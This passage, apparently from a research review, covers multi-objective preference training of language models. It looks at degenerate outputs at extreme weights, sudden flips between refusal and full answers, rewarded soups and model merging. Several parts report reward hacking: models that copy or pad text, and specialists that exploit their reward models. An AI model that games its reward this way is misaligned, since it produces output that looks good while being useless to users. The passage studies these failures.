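Copying did appear in an experiment with three rewards. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) trained a T5 model to answer questions from passages in the prompt. One reward penalised irrelevant or repeated text, another penalised factual errors, and the third favoured complete answers. They then removed one reward at a time. Two objectives still have weight in each case, so this tests the edges of the simplex rather than its corners, but it shows what each reward had been preventing.

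| Reward removed | Average length | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102 | 0.516 | 0.825 | 0.266 |
| Relevance | 179 | 0.249 | 0.771 | 0.742 |
| Factuality | 78 | 0.716 | 0.640 | −0.177 |
| Completeness | 94 | 0.565 | 0.799 | 0.123 |

Relevance is the share of clauses in which the reward model detected no irrelevance or repetition, and factuality is the share of sentences in which it detected no factual error. Completeness is a raw reward score.

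Without the relevance reward, the model copied long stretches of the passages and nearly reached the 200-token limit. Wu and colleagues print its answer to a question about the cost of raising the *Costa Concordia*, a cruise ship that capsized in 2012. The answer recounts the history of the salvage, includes the phrase "refloating, refloating" and gives the total cost twice. A reader can still find the cost, but the repetition is useless under any weights.

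The errors in the other two answers are harder to notice. Without the factuality reward, the model replied in one sentence that raising the ship had cost about $2 billion, which according to the passage was the cost of the whole disaster. Without the completeness reward, the model left out the disaster. It also gave the *Concordia* her sister ship's delivery date, although the factuality reward was still active. All three texts are grammatical, so a check for broken language would flag at most the repeated word.

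Even a small weight on relevance kept responses much shorter. When Wu and colleagues lowered the weight from 0.3 to 0.2, the average length on their test questions rose from 99 to 110. With the weight at zero, the average was 179, though on a separate set of questions.

Copying can also maximise a reward. In another LambdaMix task, the two largest Qwen models rewrote forum comments to hide personal details such as age or occupation. One objective measured how much of the original wording survived, and a model maximises it by returning the comment unchanged. For the 27-billion-parameter model, five of the eleven weights gave exactly the same pair of scores, with retained wording close to its maximum. Rewrites this close to the original would be useless to a user who wanted any privacy. Karouzos and Aletras suggest that the model was producing the same rewrites at all five weights.

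### Wrong answers in the right format

The maths task provides firmer evidence because a program, rather than a learned reward model, checked the responses. Karouzos and Aletras took school maths problems from the GSM8K dataset and attached two of seven formatting rules to each. The rules include a limit of 40 words, a ban on commas, and a requirement to write the entire response as a JSON object, a structured data format. The two objectives were to answer correctly and to follow the rules.

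On the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, moving the weight from compliance to accuracy raised accuracy from 0.470 to 0.953 and lowered compliance from 0.978 to 0.745. Both scores moved in the expected direction at every step. With all the weight on compliance, the model answered 141 of 300 problems correctly and broke 13 of 600 rules. With all the weight on accuracy, it answered 286 problems correctly and broke 153 rules.

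The accuracy corner is one-sided in an obvious way. It solves the problem and breaks about a quarter of the rules. The compliance corner is harder to judge, because the accuracy score counts an answer only if it stands inside a complete pair of answer tags. At least three kinds of response would count as wrong:

- a correct number without the tags, for instance in a JSON object that holds only the number;
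- a wrong number, because a word limit left no room for the working;
- the single word "Therefore", which obeys a rule to include that word and a rule against commas.

The first of these would be usable after a small change to the software that reads the answers, and the last is degenerate. If each rule was equally likely, about 29% of the problems had the JSON rule and about 52% had a word limit, so the first two explanations could account for a large share of the errors. The published scores do not distinguish among the three.

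Training with all the weight on compliance left the model slightly less accurate than it was before training. Karouzos and Aletras report the area covered by each method's scores, which contains every score pair that at least one of the method's settings matches or beats on both objectives. For a single model, this area is accuracy multiplied by compliance. The untrained model's area is 0.479, and compliance cannot exceed 1, so its accuracy must have been at least 0.479.

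### A wider range can be damage

The same experiment included expert routing, in which a trained router chooses among two specialists and a merged model. On the 27-billion-parameter model, routing's accuracy varied by 0.767 across the weights, compared with 0.483 for LambdaMix. Routing gives the user more control by that measure, but because accuracy cannot exceed 1, its lowest accuracy was at most 0.233, less than half that of the untrained model.

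LambdaMix's compliance corner already followed 97.8% of the rules, so routing could have gained at most another 2.2 percentage points, or 13 rules out of 600. But routing lost at least 71 more correct answers out of 300, and its settings covered a smaller area, 0.823 against LambdaMix's 0.890.

The cause is probably the compliance specialist that the router could choose. Karouzos and Aletras also averaged the same two specialists' parameters directly. With this method, accuracy never fell as its weight rose, and it varied by 0.750 in total. It was therefore lowest when compliance had all the weight and the average was just the compliance specialist, so that specialist scored at most 0.25 on accuracy. This weakens the hope, raised by Roit and colleagues' results, that larger models resist collapse, since this model was more than twice the size of their largest. It also suggests that LambdaMix's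 compliance adapter benefited from training at weights where accuracy still counted, although the experiment did not isolate that effect.

A wide range can occur without damage. On the Olmo model, expert routing had the widest range of accuracy and also the largest area (0.558, against 0.529 for LambdaMix). To compare ranges, a developer needs to know where each one starts and ends, and how the untrained model scores on the same prompts.

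### How often are corners degenerate?

None of these studies counted degenerate outputs, so there is no reliable rate. The clearest cases are the small T5 model that collapsed under the entailment reward and the repetitive copying that Wu and colleagues saw without a relevance reward. The strange outputs under the harmlessness reward may be another case. Most of the other published texts are one-sided or padded but readable, including all three LambdaMix excerpts and the large T5 model's summaries. The reply about superpowers from He and colleagues is fluent but misses the question, so it falls somewhere between these two groups.

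This suggests that putting all the weight on one objective more often produces one-sided text than broken text, at least in large models trained with a KL penalty. The printed samples are weak evidence for this, however, because authors choose which texts to print and have little reason to pick the worst. For example, Karouzos and Aletras's 9-billion-parameter model wrote 14,894 responses across the eleven weights for helpfulness against harmlessness, and the paper prints parts of three.

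Average scores cannot show whether some responses are degenerate. If 5% of the responses with all the weight on one objective were gibberish, and each scored 10 points lower on harmlessness than a normal response, the average would fall by 0.5. That is about a quarter of the 1.98 points by which that model's average harmlessness varied across all weights, so the drop would look like an ordinary trade-off.

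## Why can a small change of weight change the output abruptly?

A model that refuses a request when the weight on helpfulness is 0.5 may answer it in full at 0.6, although a user who makes that change probably expects only a slightly fuller answer. The model may also write the same text until the weight reaches 0.8 and then write something completely different.

Abrupt changes have three separate causes. There may be no response between the two extremes that earns the highest weighted sum at any weight. A weak KL penalty can make the best model switch quickly from one response to another as the weight changes. Even where the best behaviour changes gradually, training may not have taught the model to treat weights of 0.5 and 0.6 differently.

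### A compromise that no weight selects

Wang, Kidambi and colleagues describe a toy problem with one prompt and three possible responses, which score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.75, 0.75) on two objectives. For example, the prompt could ask about mixing household chemicals, with helpfulness and harmlessness as the objectives. The responses would then be a full answer, a refusal, and a compromise that names the products to keep apart but leaves out the chemistry.

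If w is the weight on helpfulness, the weighted sums are w for the full answer, 1 − w for the refusal and 0.75 for the compromise. Without a KL penalty, the best model always gives the response with the highest sum. It refuses when w is below 0.25, compromises between 0.25 and 0.75, and answers in full above 0.75. So the output changes abruptly at these two weights even though a good compromise exists.

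If the compromise's scores drop to (0.4, 0.4), no single response dominates it, because neither of the others matches it on both objectives. But its weighted sum is 0.4 at every weight, while the better of the other two has a weighted sum equal to the larger of w and 1 − w, which is at least 0.5. The compromise is therefore never optimal, and the optimum jumps from refusal to full answer at w = 0.5.

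| w | Full answer | Refusal | Compromise at (0.75, 0.75) | Compromise at (0.4, 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.4 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.4 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.4 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.4 |

On a chart of the two scores, the better compromise lies outside the straight line between the full answer and the refusal, and the worse one lies inside it. The Pareto front, the set of all Pareto-optimal trade-offs, is non-convex where it dips inside such a line, and no choice of weights selects the trade-offs in that dip.

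This limit is a classical result. Das and Dennis described it in 1997, along with the related defect that evenly spaced weights usually give unevenly spaced solutions. Vamplew and colleagues later made the same argument about reinforcement learning. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) applies it to language models and adds that a weighted sum lets a high enough helpfulness score offset a severe safety violation.

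In Wang, Kidambi and colleagues' version of the example, if there is no KL penalty, the helpfulness specialist always answers in full and the harmlessness specialist always refuses. The compromise is the best response at w = 0.5, but neither specialist ever writes it, so combining their output probabilities cannot produce it. In the researchers' test, averaging the specialists' parameters did not produce it either, but a model trained on many different preference weights did.

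### The KL penalty turns a jump into a slope

With a KL penalty, the best model gives every response some probability, and these probabilities change continuously with the weight. Take only the full answer and the refusal, and let the reference model give them equal probability. The logarithm of the odds in favour of the full answer is then

(2w − 1) / β.

With β at 0.05, this is −2 at w = 0.45 and +2 at w = 0.55, so the share of full answers rises from 12% to 88%. The rise is continuous, but a user who makes this 0.1 change in weight will usually get the opposite response. For any β, going from 12% to 88% takes a weight change of 2β.

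| β | Weight at which 12% are full answers | Weight at which 88% are |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

The top row is realistic, since Wang, Kidambi and colleagues trained with a penalty of about that strength. In the bottom row the change is gradual, but the model still refuses 12% of the time with all the weight on helpfulness.

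A good compromise also makes the change more gradual. With the (0.75, 0.75) response available and β at 0.05, the share of full answers rises from 12% at w = 0.65 to 88% at w = 0.85. This range of w is twice as wide as it is without the compromise, because the full answer differs less from the compromise than from the refusal. The (0.4, 0.4) response has very little effect because its share never exceeds 6%.

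Jiang, Huang and Chen (2026), in *SURF*, derive how fast the best trade-off moves as the weight changes. For a single prompt, the speed is

v(w) = (1/β) · √((1 − w)² + w²) · Var(r₁ − r₂),

where the variance is taken over the responses the model gives at weight w. (They measure the movement in scores from which the KL penalty has already been subtracted.) The square root only varies between about 0.71 and 1, so β and the variance matter most. When the model is undecided between two very different responses, the variance is large and a small change of weight has a large effect. Once the model has settled on one response, the variance is close to zero and the weight does almost nothing. In the two-response example with β at 0.05, the speed at w = 0.5 is about 690 times the speed at w = 0.3.

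An abrupt change can also mark the start of reward hacking, as it did with the padded answer near the helpfulness corner.

Jiang and colleagues also measured the unevenness on a small language model. They trained a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, with one reward for quality, one for faithfulness to the post, and β at 0.05. With evenly spaced weights, the largest step between neighbouring trade-offs was about 5.9 times the smallest. Each weight had its own training run, so a single model's failure to tell the weights apart cannot explain the difference, although noise in the training runs could explain part of it. The unevenness depends heavily on the task. The same ratio was 1.75 in the fishing and wood-gathering task and about 17 in a game that trades treasure against travel time.

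Their remedy spaces the settings by distance along the front instead of by weight. It trains at a set of weights, measures the distances between the resulting scores, moves the weights closer together where the scores change fastest, and repeats. On the Reddit task, this cut the average ratio from 5.9 to 2.9, but with a standard deviation of 5.35, because each estimate used only 64 prompts. A steadier measure, the standard deviation of the steps divided by their mean, fell from 0.65 to 0.30.

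A user's slider could apply the same idea by giving most of its travel to the weights where behaviour changes. In the two-response example, about 76% of the travel would cover weights between 0.45 and 0.55. The probabilities would then change smoothly along the slider, but each reply would still be either a full answer or a refusal, with the two equally likely at the halfway point.

### Smooth averages can hide jumps

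Suppose a developer tests ten prompts at eleven weights on helpfulness, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Every response is either a refusal, which scores 0 on helpfulness, or a full answer, which scores 1. Each prompt flips from refusal to answer at a different step, so average helpfulness rises by 0.1 per step, from 0 to 1. The plot of the average is a straight line, even though the model's behaviour on each prompt changes all at once.

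A second model that made every answer slightly fuller at each step would produce the same line. The two models differ in how their scores are spread across prompts. At a weight of 0.5, the first scores 0 on five prompts and 1 on the other five, while the second scores 0.5 on all ten. Between neighbouring weights, the score on a single prompt changes by as much as 1 in the first model but by at most 0.1 in the second. A developer needs several responses per prompt to measure this reliably, because a model that refuses half the time can appear to flip by chance.

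There is a good reason to expect prompts to flip at different weights. Suppose that answering gains G points of helpfulness over refusing and loses L points of harmlessness. Without a penalty, the two responses tie when

w = L / (G + L).

With G at 1, the output for a recipe request that loses 0.1 on harmlessness flips at a weight of 0.09. The output flips at 0.5 for a question about chemicals that loses 1, and at 0.8 for a question about arson that loses 4. The flip point also depends on how often the reference model refuses. If it refuses the chemicals question 100 times as often as it answers, and β is 0.05, the flip point moves from 0.5 to about 0.62.

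Users should want some of this flipping. A model that answered the recipe and arson questions at the same weight would be worse, even if its average changed no more abruptly. But a user with one question cannot tell from a smooth average whether the next small move of the slider will change the answer. Rescaling the slider cannot solve this, because each prompt has a different flip point and one scale cannot stretch around them all.

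Published curves are mostly averages of this kind. *MATO* (2026) reports smooth, well-spread fronts for three methods that involve training, as the weight on helpfulness against humour moved from 1 to 0 in steps of 0.2. Averages at six weights can look smooth even when the outputs for individual prompts change abruptly. For example, the marketing question that Karouzos and Aletras printed did not follow its model's average. A flat average can be just as misleading, since a code model's pass rate can stay the same while the model starts solving some problems and stops solving others.

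### Training that does not separate neighbouring weights

A conditioned model reads the weight as an input, but it has to learn to use it. Early in training, it does not yet do so, and an update at a weight of 0.9 on helpfulness therefore makes full answers more likely at every weight. An update at 0.1 then undoes much of that change. The model can resolve this conflict by behaving the same way at all weights. A model that has learned a little more might distinguish only "mostly helpful" from "mostly harmless". Its behaviour would then stay about the same within each of these two ranges and change abruptly between them.

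Wang, Kidambi and colleagues observed the collapse into a single behaviour when they compared models that read the weights in the prompt with models whose parameters were mixed according to the weights, using the same rewards and the same penalty. The parameter-mixing models offered a clear range of trade-offs after 10,000 training steps. The prompted model did so only after 60,000, and its range was still narrower at 90,000. A prompted model with 60 million parameters gave nearly the same trade-off at every weight, while one with 770 million had a much wider range.

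Parameter mixing still gave a good range at the smaller size, so neither the rewards nor the penalty can explain the collapse. But more parameters do not always prevent it. When Wang, Kidambi and colleagues let the preference weights change only the final layer of a model with 3 billion parameters, its trade-offs covered a small region. They suspect that one layer is too limited to represent the different behaviours.

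A flat stretch can have more than one cause. The identical scores in Karouzos and Aletras's rewriting task could come from poor training or from a low β, at which even the best model barely changes with the weight once it has settled on a response. Training a separate model at each of two neighbouring weights would help to tell these causes apart. If the separate models differ only slightly but the conditioned model jumps between the same two weights, the conditioning is probably at fault.

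*Barriers to Pareto Steerability in Preference-Conditioned LLM Alignment*, which appears on the ICLR 2026 conference site, identifies two obstacles in the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness. In the "optimization gap", the objectives' gradients (the directions in which changing the parameters improves each objective fastest) conflict, which leads to fragmented behaviour across preference weights. In the "geometric gap", a weighted sum cannot reach the non-convex parts of the Pareto front. Closing only one gap was not enough in the setting studied, so the paper evaluates a method that addresses both.

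*One Model, Many Goals* describes nearly the same pair of failures. Its method trains briefly on each preference weight separately and then combines the resulting parameters, which reduces interference between updates for different weights. It also replaces the weighted sum with a non-linear formula. The paper reports denser coverage of the front and better access to extreme settings. The steepness caused by a low β is separate from both failures and would remain even in a perfectly trained model.

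It is uncertain how badly gradients conflict. *MAPES* (2026) measured gradients for four objectives, including helpfulness and instruction-following, in a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. The cosine similarity between pairs of gradients averaged +0.51, with a minimum of +0.39, where +1 means the same direction and −1 means opposite directions. A small change to the parameters could therefore improve all four objectives at once. But for about 71% of the parameters measured, at least one objective's gradient pointed in the opposite direction from the others.

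These measurements come from the model before training on the objectives, when there is usually still room to improve all of them. Conflict between the objectives has to grow later. With two objectives and no penalty, a model that maximises the weighted sum satisfies w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ = 0, where g₁ and g₂ are the gradients of the two objectives. If both weights are positive and the gradients are not zero, the gradients point in exactly opposite directions. A positive value at the start therefore does not rule out the interference that the ICLR papers describe.

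Correcting for conflict between objectives can also distort the trade-off. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) examines a method that adjusts each update when the objectives' gradients disagree. In large models with weak or inconsistent preference data, the adjustment can be too strong and push the model towards the objective the user cares about less. The paper proposes clipping the gradients, which limits their size.

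### Reaching the compromise by other means

The geometric gap can disappear when scores are averaged across responses. Jiang and colleagues show that if a model can assign any probabilities to its responses, the set of average scores it can achieve is convex. With a KL penalty, each point on the front can then be reached by some choice of weights. In the three-response example, a model that gives the full answer half the time and the refusal half the time averages (0.5, 0.5), which beats (0.4, 0.4) on both objectives.

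A real network has limited capacity and cannot produce every mixture of behaviours for every prompt. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) proves that, for linear models trained on several tasks, weighted sums cannot reach the whole Pareto front. This makes a geometric gap in language models plausible but does not show how large it would be.

A developer can also use random mixtures deliberately, as Vamplew and colleagues proposed for reinforcement learning. Before each conversation, a program could choose the helpfulness specialist with probability q and the harmlessness specialist otherwise. The average scores in the example are then (q, 1 − q), which change linearly with q. However, the developer has to keep both specialists available, and the same user may get a full answer one day and a refusal the next. The (0.4, 0.4) response is better for someone who asks only once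 and wants some help with some caution, because each reply from the mixture scores 0 on one objective.

A non-linear formula can select that response directly. The Tchebycheff method looks at how far each score falls short of the best possible value, multiplies each shortfall by its weight, and picks the response whose larger result is smallest. With a best value of 1 on both objectives, it minimises

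max{ w(1 − r₁), (1 − w)(1 − r₂) }.

At w = 0.5 this gives 0.5 for the full answer, 0.5 for the refusal and 0.3 for the (0.4, 0.4) compromise, which therefore wins. All weights between 0.375 and 0.625 now produce the compromise, but the output still changes abruptly at those two weights.

The developer has to apply this formula to each response, not to the average scores. If it were applied to averages, the half-and-half mixture would beat the compromise again, because it averages (0.5, 0.5) and its larger weighted shortfall would be only 0.25.

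The method also needs a best value for each objective, and a learned reward model has no natural maximum. Setting both best values at 2 instead of 1 would shrink the range of weights that favor the compromise to between 0.44 and 0.56. Training is also harder, because for any one response only the objective with the larger weighted shortfall affects the result. *One Model, Many Goals* uses a smoothed version, which avoids the sharp switch between objectives. Shi and colleagues' rule for multiplying specialists' token probabilities depends on the rewards being added, so it does not apply here.

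Developers could also keep a population of different models and improve it with an evolutionary algorithm. According to *Evolutionary Soups* (2026), such methods can cover non-convex fronts but are too inefficient for large language models. Averaging the parameters of a few models takes much less compute. But Roy, So and Ma (2025), in *Preference Optimization on Pareto Sets*, note that the set of Pareto-optimal solutions is generally non-convex, so the average of two good models may not be a good model.

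## Does interpolating between merged models stay reliable near the corners?

At a corner, one specialist has a merging coefficient of 1 and the others have 0, so the merged model is that specialist. If the specialist pads its answers or refuses harmless requests, the merged model does too. This happened to the averaged maths model when compliance had all the weight. Near a corner, the other specialists contribute a little, which may or may not remove the fault.

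### Making a rewarded soup

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, proposed a way to build a merged model for any preference weight. It has four steps:

1. Start from one model. For text, they used a Llama model with 7 billion parameters that could already follow instructions.
2. Make one copy per reward, and train each copy by reinforcement learning on its own reward alone.
3. Average the specialists' parameters, θ = λ₁θ₁ + λ₂θ₂ + …, with merging coefficients λᵢ that are non-negative and sum to 1.
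4. Set the coefficients equal to the user's weights, or try several combinations on validation prompts and keep the best.

Changing the preference weights later takes little compute because training ends with the second step and only one network has to run. The usual alternative is to train a separate model on the weighted sum of rewards for every setting a user might want. Rame and colleagues used such models as their benchmark.

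The specialists need to start from the same pre-trained model. Networks are not linear in their parameters, and the average of two networks trained from scratch usually performs badly. Specialists with a shared start tend to stay close together, and their average then usually works.

### What linear mode connectivity guarantees

Linear mode connectivity is the property that makes this averaging work. Rame and colleagues define it as the condition that, for every reward R_k and all coefficients in the simplex,

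R_k( Σᵢ λᵢθᵢ ) ≥ Σᵢ λᵢ R_k(θᵢ).

The merged model scores at least as well on each reward as the weighted average of the specialists' scores. For example, if the helpfulness specialist scores 8 on helpfulness and the harmlessness specialist scores 4, then merging them with coefficients of 0.9 and 0.1 must give a model that scores at least 7.6.

At a corner, the two sides of the inequality are identical, so the condition holds however bad the specialist's text is. Near a corner, it guarantees little more than the specialist's own score. Suppose the condition also applied to scores from a held-out reward model, which gave the helpfulness specialist 2 points because of its padding and gave the other specialist 6. At coefficients of 0.9 and 0.1, the merged model would need to score only 2.4, so it could keep most of the padding and still satisfy the condition.

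Other papers use weaker definitions. *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (2026), which merges an ordinary chat model with a reasoning model, counts a barrier only where the merged model's loss exceeds the worse endpoint's by some margin. Under this definition, there is no barrier even if the merged model is as bad as the worse endpoint.

Rame and colleagues prove their condition for a simplified case in which each reward falls with the square of the distance from its specialist:

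R_i(θ) = R_i(θ_i) − η_i ‖θ − θ_i‖².

The constant η_i sets how steeply the reward falls. A function of this shape is concave, so its value at an average of several points is at least the average of its values at those points, as the condition requires. The best parameters for a weighted sum of such rewards are also an average of the specialists' parameters, with coefficients proportional to wᵢηᵢ. The proof depends on rewards being roughly quadratic, which is plausible only if the specialists' parameters stay close together. It also assumes that each specialist has reached the peak of its own reward.

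In a more realistic version, the steepness differs from one parameter to the next, although both rewards must still curve along the same directions. Each parameter then has its own best coefficient. With a weight of 0.1 on the second objective, the second specialist's coefficient should be 0.53 for a parameter to which the second reward is ten times as sensitive as the first, and 0.01 for a parameter with the opposite ratio. A soup has to use one number for both. If each reward falls by the same amount Δ between its own specialist and the other one, the resulting loss is at most

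Δ · w²(1 − w)²(M − 1)² / ( w(1 − w)(M − 1)² + M ),

where w is the weight on the second objective and M is the largest ratio between the two rewards' steepness in any parameter. With M at 10, this limit is 17% of Δ at w = 0.5, 4% at w = 0.1 and zero at the corner. According to this theory, soups should be weakest in the middle of the range and strongest at its ends. But it measures strength by the training rewards, so a specialist that exploits its reward model also counts as strong.

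### Summaries, images and captions

Rame and colleagues tested soups on two summarisation tasks, with one reward for completeness and another for factual accuracy. They compared whole fronts by hypervolume, here the area between a front and an ideal point, so lower is better. On news articles, the soup's hypervolume was 0.367, about 8% worse than the 0.340 of separately trained models. On Reddit posts, the soup was slightly better, at 1.176 compared with 1.186.

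These figures provide almost no information about the corners. With all the weight on one reward, both methods use a model trained on that reward alone, so their results should differ only by chance. Hypervolume also increases when a model raises its score by hacking a reward.

An experiment with images is more informative about the region next to a corner. Rame and colleagues used a diffusion model with 2.2 billion parameters and two reward models, ava and cafe, that score how attractive an image is. To make a specialist for each reward, they generated 10,000 images, discarded the lower-scoring half and trained on the rest. They then merged the two specialists, giving cafe a coefficient of 0.1 or 0.2 and ava the remainder. The merged model scored higher than the ava specialist on both rewards, even though the cafe specialist alone scored poorly on ava.

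This result contradicts the quadratic model, in which no model can score higher than a specialist on the specialist's own reward. The ava specialist had evidently not reached the maximum ava reward. For similar cases, Rame and colleagues suggest that averaging reduces the random variation between training runs. If so, a user can sometimes move slightly away from a corner without lowering that corner's reward. The result does not show that the merged model hacked its reward any less, since ava was the reward used in training.

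Their captioning experiment comes closer to that question. They trained one specialist on BLEU1 and another on ROUGE, two formulas that compare a caption with human-written ones, and scored the merged models on several related formulas that neither specialist had optimised. The merged models generally did better than both specialists. On BLEU2, which is closely related to BLEU1, the best coefficients were near the BLEU1 corner. One would expect these results if each specialist had overfitted its own metric, although formulas this similar could also miss the same errors.

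Soups did less well when the rewards were opposed. In the image experiment, adding a third reward that tended to fall as image quality rose made the results worse. Rame and colleagues expect antagonistic rewards to push specialists further apart, which weakens both the connectivity and the proof. They report good results after doubling the training length for news summaries and captions, so longer training alone did not break connectivity in those tasks.

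### Strong at the corners, weaker in between

Experiments by Wang, Kidambi and colleagues match the theory's prediction. Their method, Conditional Language Policy, also mixes sets of parameters according to the weights, but it trains them together on randomly drawn weights. They compared it with soups on a T5 model with 220 million parameters, using three rewards for summaries and 13 weight settings. The soup scored higher at all three corners, but the version of their method that mixes all parameters consistently scored higher at the intermediate settings.

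The soup outperformed the jointly trained model at the corners, even though each specialist trained for 10,000 steps and the joint model for 30,000. But each specialist spent every step at its own corner, whereas the joint model trained on preference weights drawn uniformly from the simplex. Only 1% of such draws give a particular objective a weight above 0.9, so the joint model spent about 300 steps near each corner.

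These scores are training rewards, so the soup's lead at the corners may reflect better summaries or more thorough reward hacking. In Gemini's comparisons of summaries from a larger T5 model at weights of 0.8 and 0.2, joint training beat soups by 4.9% when the method mixed all parameters and by 9.5% when it mixed only the attention layers. By this measure, the soup had already lost its advantage at 0.8.

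*Evolutionary Soups* reports a similar pattern on newer tasks, using scores rescaled to a common range. On a two-objective task, the soup scored 0.960 with all the weight on the second objective, about level with the best of six methods. At weights of 0.3 and 0.7, it scored 0.651, while combining the specialists' token probabilities scored 0.691. The gap between the soup's scores at the corner and at the intermediate weights may partly reflect luck in training, since a model trained separately for that corner, which should have matched the specialist, scored only 0.65 in a single run.

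### When the specialists' outputs barely overlap

Combining token probabilities is easier to analyse than averaging parameters. The analysis is still relevant to soups, because averaging two networks' parameters gives nearly the same result as averaging their outputs when the networks are close. If both specialists are exactly optimal, the combination is optimal at every weight. Real specialists are not, and Wang, Kidambi and colleagues derive how much their errors can matter. If each specialist falls short of its best possible value by at most ε, the combination at weight w on the second objective falls short by at most a constant times

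ε · [ (1 − w)·C₁^w + w·C₂^(1−w) + 1/p_min² ].

C₁ is the largest ratio, over all responses, of the second specialist's probability to the first's. C₂ is the largest ratio of the first's probability to the second's, and p_min is the smallest probability that either specialist gives to any relevant response. C₁ and C₂ measure how well each specialist's outputs cover the other's. The table shows the sum of the first two terms when C₁ and C₂ both equal C.

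| Weight on second objective | C = 10 | C = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 1.1 | 8,700 |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 25,000 |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 1,000 |

The terms are small everywhere when overlap is good, but when it is poor they are largest close to the corner, though not at it. At a weight of 0.1, the combination mostly generates responses typical of the first specialist, but it still multiplies in the second specialist's probabilities for them. The second specialist almost never produces such responses, so training has hardly corrected its probabilities for them, and they can be badly wrong without increasing ε much. At the corner itself, the second specialist's errors have no effect because its weight is zero.

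If one specialist gives zero probability to a response that the other can produce, the ratio is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. A weak KL penalty makes near-zero probabilities common. In the earlier example, where the only responses are a full answer and a refusal, the ideal harmlessness specialist at β = 0.05 gives the full answer about once in 485 million responses. No training run would sample enough responses to learn that probability accurately.

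The bound is too loose to use as an estimate. Neither ratio can exceed 1/p_min, so the last term is always larger than the first two combined, even at a corner, where the true shortfall is at most ε. The bound is useful because it shows that poor overlap is the source of the problem. It is also only an upper limit, so a particular pair of specialists might combine well despite a large C.

Poor overlap also explains why a mixture of specialists without a KL penalty misses the compromise that scored 0.75 on both objectives. With a penalty, each specialist gives the compromise a small probability, and multiplying the specialists' probabilities can make it likely. At β = 0.05, each ideal specialist produces the compromise 0.7% of the time, but the equally weighted combination produces it 99% of the time, because each specialist gives the other's most likely response a probability far below 0.7%.

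This recovery depends on the specialists assigning the right probabilities to rare responses. Suppose training reduces the compromise's probability to one in a million in both specialists and leaves the other probabilities nearly unchanged. Each specialist loses only 0.0003 points on its own objective, too little to notice in an evaluation. But in the combination, the compromise's share falls from 99% to 1%, and the average score at equal weights drops by about 0.25 points. Training at intermediate weights avoids the problem because it rewards the model for writing the compromise.

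### Do current specialists drift too far apart?

Most of the evidence above comes from models from 2022 and 2023. Developers now train specialists for much longer, often on reasoning or multi-step tasks, so the specialists' parameters could end up too far apart for interpolation to stay reliable.

In two studies of Qwen models, reinforcement learning moved parameters less than supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example responses. *Train4Merge* (2026) compared specialists trained by each method from the same 9-billion-parameter model and found that, at similar task performance, those trained by reinforcement learning had moved less far from it. *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues, 2026) found a larger difference in a 4-billion-parameter model trained on maths. Online reinforcement learning, in which the model learns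 from responses it has just generated, changed the parameters about a tenth as much as supervised training did, and in an almost perpendicular direction.

Perpendicular parameter changes do not necessarily prevent merging. When Nikolich and colleagues repeated supervised training with a different random seed, the two changes had a cosine similarity of only 0.07 to 0.36, yet the model halfway between them had almost no extra loss. They did not report testing a merge of the online-trained models.

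They do report one sharp barrier, between a model trained by a reward-weighted method and one trained by DPO, which learns from preference pairs. The evidence for it is weak. The three losses along the path are 3.82, 7.06 and 8.64, which rise steadily towards the DPO model's own loss. The measure also penalises models that reason at length before answering, as the DPO model does. That model solved the most maths problems of the six compared, despite ranking as the worst endpoint on this measure.

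*Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) found that parameters move almost in a straight line during reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards. A linear fit explained at least 70% of the variation in every setting tested, on models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. If preference training behaves similarly, reducing a specialist's coefficient from 1 to 0.9 resembles returning to an earlier stage of its training and adding a small part of the other specialist. Since reward hacking tends to grow as training continues, a small step away from the corner might undo some of it, though no experiment described here tests this directly.

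A low loss barrier between models does not guarantee a good merged model. In *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026) trained Qwen specialists with 0.8 to 4 billion parameters in five domains, for up to five times the number of steps that gave the lowest validation loss. The barrier between pairs, measured as the highest loss on the path minus the average loss of the endpoints, grew with training but stayed below 0.35. Plain averaging of all five still lowered accuracy by 14 to 23 percentage points. In the largest model, refusals of harmful requests fell from 25.5% to 6%.

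This result raises a concern about rewarded soups, which also use plain averaging, but it applies to the middle of the simplex. Each of the five specialists had a coefficient of 0.2, which shrinks its changes to a fifth, whereas a coefficient of 0.9 would keep most of them. The specialists also came from supervised training, which tends to move parameters further. TIES, a merging method that drops small changes and resolves sign conflicts before averaging, improved with longer training and reached 68.5% refusals.

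The clearest sign of excessive drift comes from an industry paper, *Branch and Consolidate* (2026), which describes six specialists that had "substantially diverged" from their shared starting model. The best parameter-merging method recovered 42.3% of their average improvement over that model. The paper's own method, which trains a single student on the specialists' feedback about its responses, recovered 97.0%. The merged model had to keep six skills at once, which is harder than trading off two objectives near one corner. *Replay, Don't Resample* (2026), on specialists for long tasks, also describes merging as often suboptimal, though as background to its own method.

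Merged models can still be useful starting points for training. *Beyond Policy Discrepancy* (2026) merged specialists trained by reinforcement learning, then trained a student starting from the merged model. With the same training budget, this worked better than starting the student from the model that the specialists were all trained from.

The starting model also matters. *Diffract* (2026) merged models that had continued pre-training on different kinds of text, such as maths and code. When the starting model had seen only 20 billion tokens, the merged models' maths performance fell below the straight line between the endpoints. After 4 trillion tokens, it was above the line, as linear mode connectivity requires. At every stage, though, training directly on a mixture of the data worked better than merging, much as joint training beat soups at intermediate weights.

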